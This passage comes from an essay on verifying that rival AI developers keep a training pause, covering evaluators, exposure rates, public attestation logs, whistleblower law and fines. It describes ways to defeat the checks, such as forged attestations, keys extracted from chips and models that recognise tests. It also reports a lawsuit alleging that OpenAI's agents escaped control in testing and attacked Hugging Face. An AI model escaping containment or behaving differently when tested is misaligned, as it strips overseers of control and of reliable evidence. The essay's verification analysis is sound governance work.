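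Both precautions weaken the evidence. Employees will say less with a company observer in the room, and METR has asked for private interviews. As suspicious rivals, Alder and Birch would most want one evaluator to examine them both by the same standard, but exclusivity would prevent that. A milder rule could let an organisation work at both companies but require separate teams that don't share notes.

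Alder can keep some secrets without weakening the proof. Anthropic, for example, withholds the architecture of its models (the design of the network) from METR. To find out whether a run has started, Birch needs to know what the chips were doing, not the architecture. But some evidence could also reveal secrets. A record of how much computation Alder spent on each experiment would help an evaluator rule out a forbidden run, but would also show a competitor which ideas Alder considered promising.

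Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having AI systems summarise it. Financial audits and company takeovers already use the first method. The second needs caution because researchers in the Hugging Face investigation found that their AI agents often left out key details. If a summary omitted an unexplained cluster of chips, a developer could pass an inspection it should have failed.

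Alder and Birch could also agree in advance on a single question for the evaluator to answer for Birch, such as whether Alder has started a training run above a certain size. The evaluator would see whatever it needed inside Alder but tell Birch only "yes", "no" or "Alder did not let us find out". None of these answers would help Birch build a better model. Alder and Birch would have to allow the third answer from the start, because an evaluator limited to yes or no might have to guess if Alder denied it access.

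## Exposure, withdrawal and punishment after a mark is issued

A forger that gets past the test, the chip and the evaluator can still be found out later. If Birch learns that Alder's certificate is false, Birch can stop waiting, and Alder loses any further benefit from the certificate. An honest developer has no forgery to hide, so the same certificate is worth more to it than to a forger.

### What exposure takes away

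Suppose a mark brings its holder v a year for as long as Birch believes it. Let r now stand for the holder's discount rate, so that r = 0.1 makes a gain next year worth roughly 10% less than the same gain today. An honest holder that keeps its mark indefinitely has something worth

v/r.

Let h now stand for the rate at which forgeries come to light, per year. A forgery then survives t years with probability e^(−ht), and discounting shrinks a gain t years away by a factor of e^(−rt). Multiplying these by v and adding up over all future years gives the value of the mark to a forger:

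v/(r + h).

The risk of exposure therefore works like an extra discount rate that only forgers face. With r = 0.1 and h = 0.4, a forgery lasts two and a half years on average, and the mark is worth 10v to an honest holder and 2v to a forger.

This lowers the demands on the test. The table uses the deterrence condition with v = 10, a penalty of 50 for failing the test and a forging cost of 5.

| Exposure rate (h) | Average time to exposure | Value of a false mark | Highest f that deters forgery |
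|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 100 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 50 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 years | 20 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 13 months | 10 | 0.92 |

The test has to stop nearly two in three forgers if there is no exposure, but only just over one in five at h = 0.4. So even if Alder has a disguise that fools every version of the test 60% of the time, Birch may still be able to rely on the mark, because forgeries tend to be exposed later.

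Honest developers can also lose their marks if they are wrongly accused. If one in twenty lost theirs this way each year, a mark would be worth 67 to an honest holder instead of 100.

### When the gain comes early

The formula assumes that the mark benefits its holder at the same rate forever. In a race, the benefit may last only a few months, until one developer has a lead that nobody can overturn. If it lasts T years, an honest holder gets v(1 − e^(−rT))/r and a forger gets v(1 − e^(−(r+h)T))/(r + h). The table keeps r at 0.1 and h at 0.4.

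| How long the mark pays | Honest holder | Forger | Forger's value as a share of the honest holder's |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | 10v | 2v | 20% |
| 10 years | 6.3v | 2.0v | 31% |
| 2 years | 1.8v | 1.3v | 70% |
| 6 months | 0.49v | 0.44v | 91% |

If Birch agrees to wait six months, later exposure protects it very little. Forgeries would have to be exposed after about five weeks on average to bring the forger's share back down to 20%. Even five weeks is too slow if the first month of secret training is worth more than all the rest.

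A penalty can still apply after the race ends, though. If Alder forfeits a deposit of E no matter how late the forgery is exposed, the expected loss in today's money is E·h/(r + h), or 0.8E with these numbers. A deposit of about 0.55v would then cancel the forger's gain from a six-month mark. A neutral party has to hold the deposit for years after the agreement ends, and v has to include everything Alder would gain by winning.

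### A forged certificate for Google

The longest record of withdrawing digital marks comes from the web. When someone visits a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate. In it, a company called a certificate authority attests that a particular encryption key belongs to that site. Each browser comes with a list of authorities it trusts. In 2011, almost any authority on the list could certify almost any site, so an attacker only needed to break into the least secure one.

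In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one dated 10 July that covered all of Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in that month and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and told neither the public nor the browser makers. In August somebody used that certificate to intercept connections to Google from around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. Most browsers accepted the certificate because it was signed with DigiNotar's own key.

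It came to light at the end of August because Google's Chrome browser carried its own list of the keys that Google's sites were supposed to use. Chrome warned a user in Iran, who asked about the warning on a Google help forum. Within days the main browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates for its own websites, took over the company's operations, and DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

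Seven weeks is fast compared with the rest of the table, but it was too slow to protect the people whose email the attacker had read. The punishment was as heavy as a company can suffer, but it fell on the careless certifier and on customers who had to replace good certificates. The attacker lost only a certificate that had already served its purpose. Between Alder and Birch, dropping a certifier that had signed a false certificate would make other certifiers more careful, but Alder also needs to lose something if the false certificate was its own.

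### A certifier too large to drop

Symantec was much bigger. In 2015 Google found that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. Symantec said it was an internal test and dismissed the employees responsible, but further searches turned up many more certificates that it shouldn't have issued. In 2017 Google said the total had grown to at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec replied that only 127 were improper and that none had harmed anyone.

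In early 2015, Symantec had issued more than 30% of the valid certificates on the web, so withdrawing trust from all of them overnight would have broken many honest websites. Google instead withdrew Chrome's trust in stages, finishing in October 2018, about nineteen months after first proposing it. Meanwhile, Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in the buyer.

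In Strausz's model, a monopoly makes a certifier harder to bribe, but only if its audience can drop it. An audience with no alternative may have to keep using a certifier it no longer trusts. If METR were the only organisation able to examine Alder, Birch couldn't reject METR's certificates without ending the agreement. To avoid this, Alder and Birch could name a replacement in advance and pay it to stay ready.

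Short expiry dates also help, because a certificate lapses unless someone renews it. Cancelling a web certificate early has never worked reliably, since many browsers accept a certificate if they can't reach the service that lists the cancelled ones. In 2025 browser makers and certificate authorities agreed to cut the maximum life of a web certificate in stages from 398 days to 47 by 2029.

### How a public log exposes a false certificate

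After DigiNotar, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that makes it hard to use a false certificate in secret.

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the certificate.
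4. The browser rejects a certificate that doesn't carry enough valid timestamps.
5. Website owners search the logs for certificates in their own names and report any they didn't order.
6. Other watchers check that the logs haven't dropped or altered any entries.

The last step relies on hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier. A log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one is left, which it signs. Altering any old entry would change that final hash. The log can prove that it contains a particular entry without sending the whole list, and for a billion entries the proof takes only about 30 hashes. A dishonest log operator could still show different lists to different people, but if they compare the signed hashes they received and find two that contradict each other, the signatures prove that the operator cheated.

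Browsers that enforce the system reject a false certificate for Google if it isn't in the logs, and Google can see it if it is. The unrequested google.com certificate came to light because Symantec had logged it. Chrome has required logging for all newly issued public certificates since 2018. The logs raise h a great deal at little expense, but they don't prevent forgery, and an attacker may still be able to use a certificate for hours or days before anyone reacts.

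### A log of AI attestations

Alder and Birch could copy most of this. They could agree to ignore any certificate or attestation that isn't in a public log, and other developers and certifiers could do the same.

The difficulty is in the fifth step. Google can spot a false certificate because it knows which certificates it ordered. But if Alder falsely attests that it hasn't started a training run, only Alder knows the truth. Birch can learn from the entry only that Alder made the claim.

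So a log exposes a false attestation only when the entry conflicts with something else somebody knows. For example, Alder might tell Birch that it owns 10,000 chips and tell another rival that it owns 12,000. One chip might appear to sign from two buildings at once, or a single key might sign more marks than the rivals' agreed limit allows. A certifier might issue fifty reports with the same wording. If the log also recorded applications and refusals, Birch could see that Alder had tried four certifiers before finding one that passed it.

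Stolen hardware keys are the closest parallel to the website owner's case. Suppose Alder extracts a key from a chip that belongs to a cloud company. The cloud company could check the log and find attestations its machine never made, just as Google found a certificate it never ordered. But if Alder extracts the key from one of its own chips, Alder is the only owner who could report the false attestations.

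The log preserves what Alder claimed and when, so Alder can't quietly edit the claim after a former employee contradicts it. The log can't reveal chips that never sign anything, a model that recognised it was being tested, or a bribe.

A public log may also reveal too much. Web certificates have revealed the names of sites that companies hadn't announced, and entries about chips and training runs would be far more sensitive. Alder could log only the hash of each statement and send the text to Birch privately. This would still prevent Alder from changing the wording or the date later, but rivals would find contradictions between the statements Alder sent them only if they compared the texts.

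### Employees who know

Many of Alder's employees may know about a secret run that the log can't show. Suppose 50 people know, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it each year. Then h is about 0.5, and a false mark that would otherwise benefit Alder indefinitely is worth about 1.7v. If fear of dismissal lowers each person's chance to 0.2%, h falls to 0.1 and the false mark is worth 5v. Protecting people who speak up could therefore help Birch as much as a considerable improvement in the test.

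Under California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), a developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to stop them from doing so. A false safety statement can be such a breach. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

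Illinois copied these protections, but New York's equivalent law lacks them, according to DLA Piper (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the Illinois law creates confidential reporting channels.

The California rules cover employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only schedules jobs on Alder's chips may not qualify and would have to rely on the state's older whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, changes to the bill removed contractors from the new protections, and a contractor may well be the person who installs the hidden chips.

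The larger gap for Birch is that the law doesn't mention reports to outside evaluators or rivals. It protects an employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The state keeps these reports out of public records, and the Attorney General's yearly summaries, due from January 2027, will be anonymous and combined. An official could therefore know about Alder's secret run for months without Birch finding out.

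Alder and Birch could close this gap by contract. Each could promise not to punish anyone who tells the evaluator about a breach of their agreement, and to pay the first person with proof a share of the forfeited deposit. A reward would also attract some false reports, so the evaluator should look for confirmation before withdrawing a mark.

### Fines for false safety statements

Three American states have passed laws against false or misleading safety statements by developers of the most powerful models. In California and New York, the ban covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the fines in the table apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The table also includes the closest provision in the EU AI Act.

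| Law | Fines available from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |

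The New York figures come from New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois figures from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York both started with higher maximum penalties. California's legislators cut theirs from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill. New York's first version of the RAISE Act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

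The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, and whether a large developer is following its published safety framework. If Alder wrote its pause into that framework, a false attestation to Birch would probably break these laws. Training in secret would be a second violation, since large developers must also comply with their frameworks. But California and New York let a developer change its framework and publish the change up to 30 days later, so Alder might be able to end its pause lawfully without telling Birch for a month, provided it made no false statement in the meantime.

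California, New York and Illinois all exempt statements made in good faith, but California and New York also require the statement to have been reasonable in the circumstances. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the Illinois exemption. These exemptions protect an honest developer whose model had learned to recognise a test without anyone knowing. They also give a careful forger a possible defence, so the average fine will be lower than the maximum.

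These fines are tiny next to the companies' income. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in September. The next table applies the deterrence condition to each fine, assuming that forging costs $1 million and that the test passes 30% of forgers. It also assumes that every forger that fails the test pays the maximum fine, which makes the fines look like a stronger deterrent than they probably are.

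| Fine | Most valuable mark it would protect | Time Anthropic takes to earn the fine |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5.7 million | 8 minutes |
| $3 million | $10 million | 24 minutes |
| $1.95 billion (3% of $65 billion) | $4.6 billion | 11 days |

A mark that could delay a rival's training run is worth far more than $10 million. If Alder made a false statement every week for six months and New York treated each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would rise to $76 million. If the false marks were worth $1 billion in total, Alder would still gain far more than it paid.

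The European fine is large enough to matter, although it depends on the previous year's turnover, which is much lower than the current rate for companies growing this fast. But the fine applies to misleading information that a developer gives the European Commission in answer to a request, so it does not cover a private attestation from Alder to Birch. It would help Birch only if the Commission asked Alder the same question.

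Birch can't sue under any of the state laws, because only a state's attorney general can seek the fines. The laws themselves may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that those in California and New York could be prime targets for President Trump's order directing federal agencies to challenge state rules on AI. A contract between Alder and Birch, with its own deposit, wouldn't depend on these laws.

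### California's case against OpenAI

The first large test of these ideas in court relies on an older law. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, partly over what the company had said about its safeguards. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled users and the public by repeatedly assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

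OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the July attack on Hugging Face. No court has ruled on the allegations.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing over alleged false statements under its Unfair Competition Law and wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation, but the total could be very large if a court counted every user who relied on a false assurance. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct.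 That remedy would suit marks between rivals much better than a fixed fine because it grows with what the forger gained, although it wouldn't recover a technical lead.

The alleged gap between what OpenAI said and what it did became public because its agents attacked another company, which noticed and told OpenAI. A secret training run would have no victim to report it. Even with a victim, the state took four months to file its case, and it says OpenAI still hasn't answered detailed questions. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, so the suit may bring out more. But a six-month pause that began in July would be long over by the time a judge decides.

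### How fines can hurt honest firms

Janssen and Roy (2019), in *Regulating Product Communication*, find that fines for false claims can leave honest firms worse off too. In their model, two firms compete, and each knows only its own product's quality. Each sets a price and decides whether to claim that its product is good. Making the claim costs money even if it's true, and a firm that lies also expects to pay a fine.

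Suppose a good product is worth 10 to a buyer and costs 4 to make, while a bad one is worth 5 and costs 2. Selling the good one creates a surplus of 6 and selling the bad one creates 3, so 3 of surplus is lost whenever a bad product sells even though a good one was available.

Without a fine, claims prove nothing, so the seller of a good product signals its quality by charging a high price. This works only if sellers of bad products earn enough at low prices not to copy the high price. Sellers of bad products must therefore make some sales even when the rival's product is good, which causes the waste.

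A moderate fine makes claims somewhat believable. Sellers of good products then pay to make claims, because a believable claim lets them cut their prices without looking like sellers of bad products. But sellers of bad products are still tempted to copy the sellers of good ones, and they still need profits of their own to keep them from doing so. The waste remains, and the cost of the claims adds to it. Janssen and Roy conclude that low fines are always worse than none.

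A high fine can remove the waste, because sellers of bad products then won't lie even if they earn nothing. This helps only if true claims are cheap. If they are expensive, sellers of good products can't recover the cost in such a competitive market, and having no fine is better. Fines often reduce the profits of both kinds of firm by making competition fiercer, so an industry's united opposition to a fine doesn't show that every firm in it lies. In the main version of the model nobody lies, and the fine does harm by changing what buyers believe.

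Arguedas and Blanco reach a more favourable result for fines on false environmental claims, but it depends on honest firms being able to state their quality for free. AI developers can rarely prove their claims for free, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

Alder and Birch could face a similar problem with their customers, since a fine of $1 million or $3 million looks like the kind Janssen and Roy warn about. Such a fine might make signed safety statements just credible enough that customers expect them. Honest developers would then have to pay for the lawyers and auditors behind those statements, while a forger with billions at stake would sign anyway.
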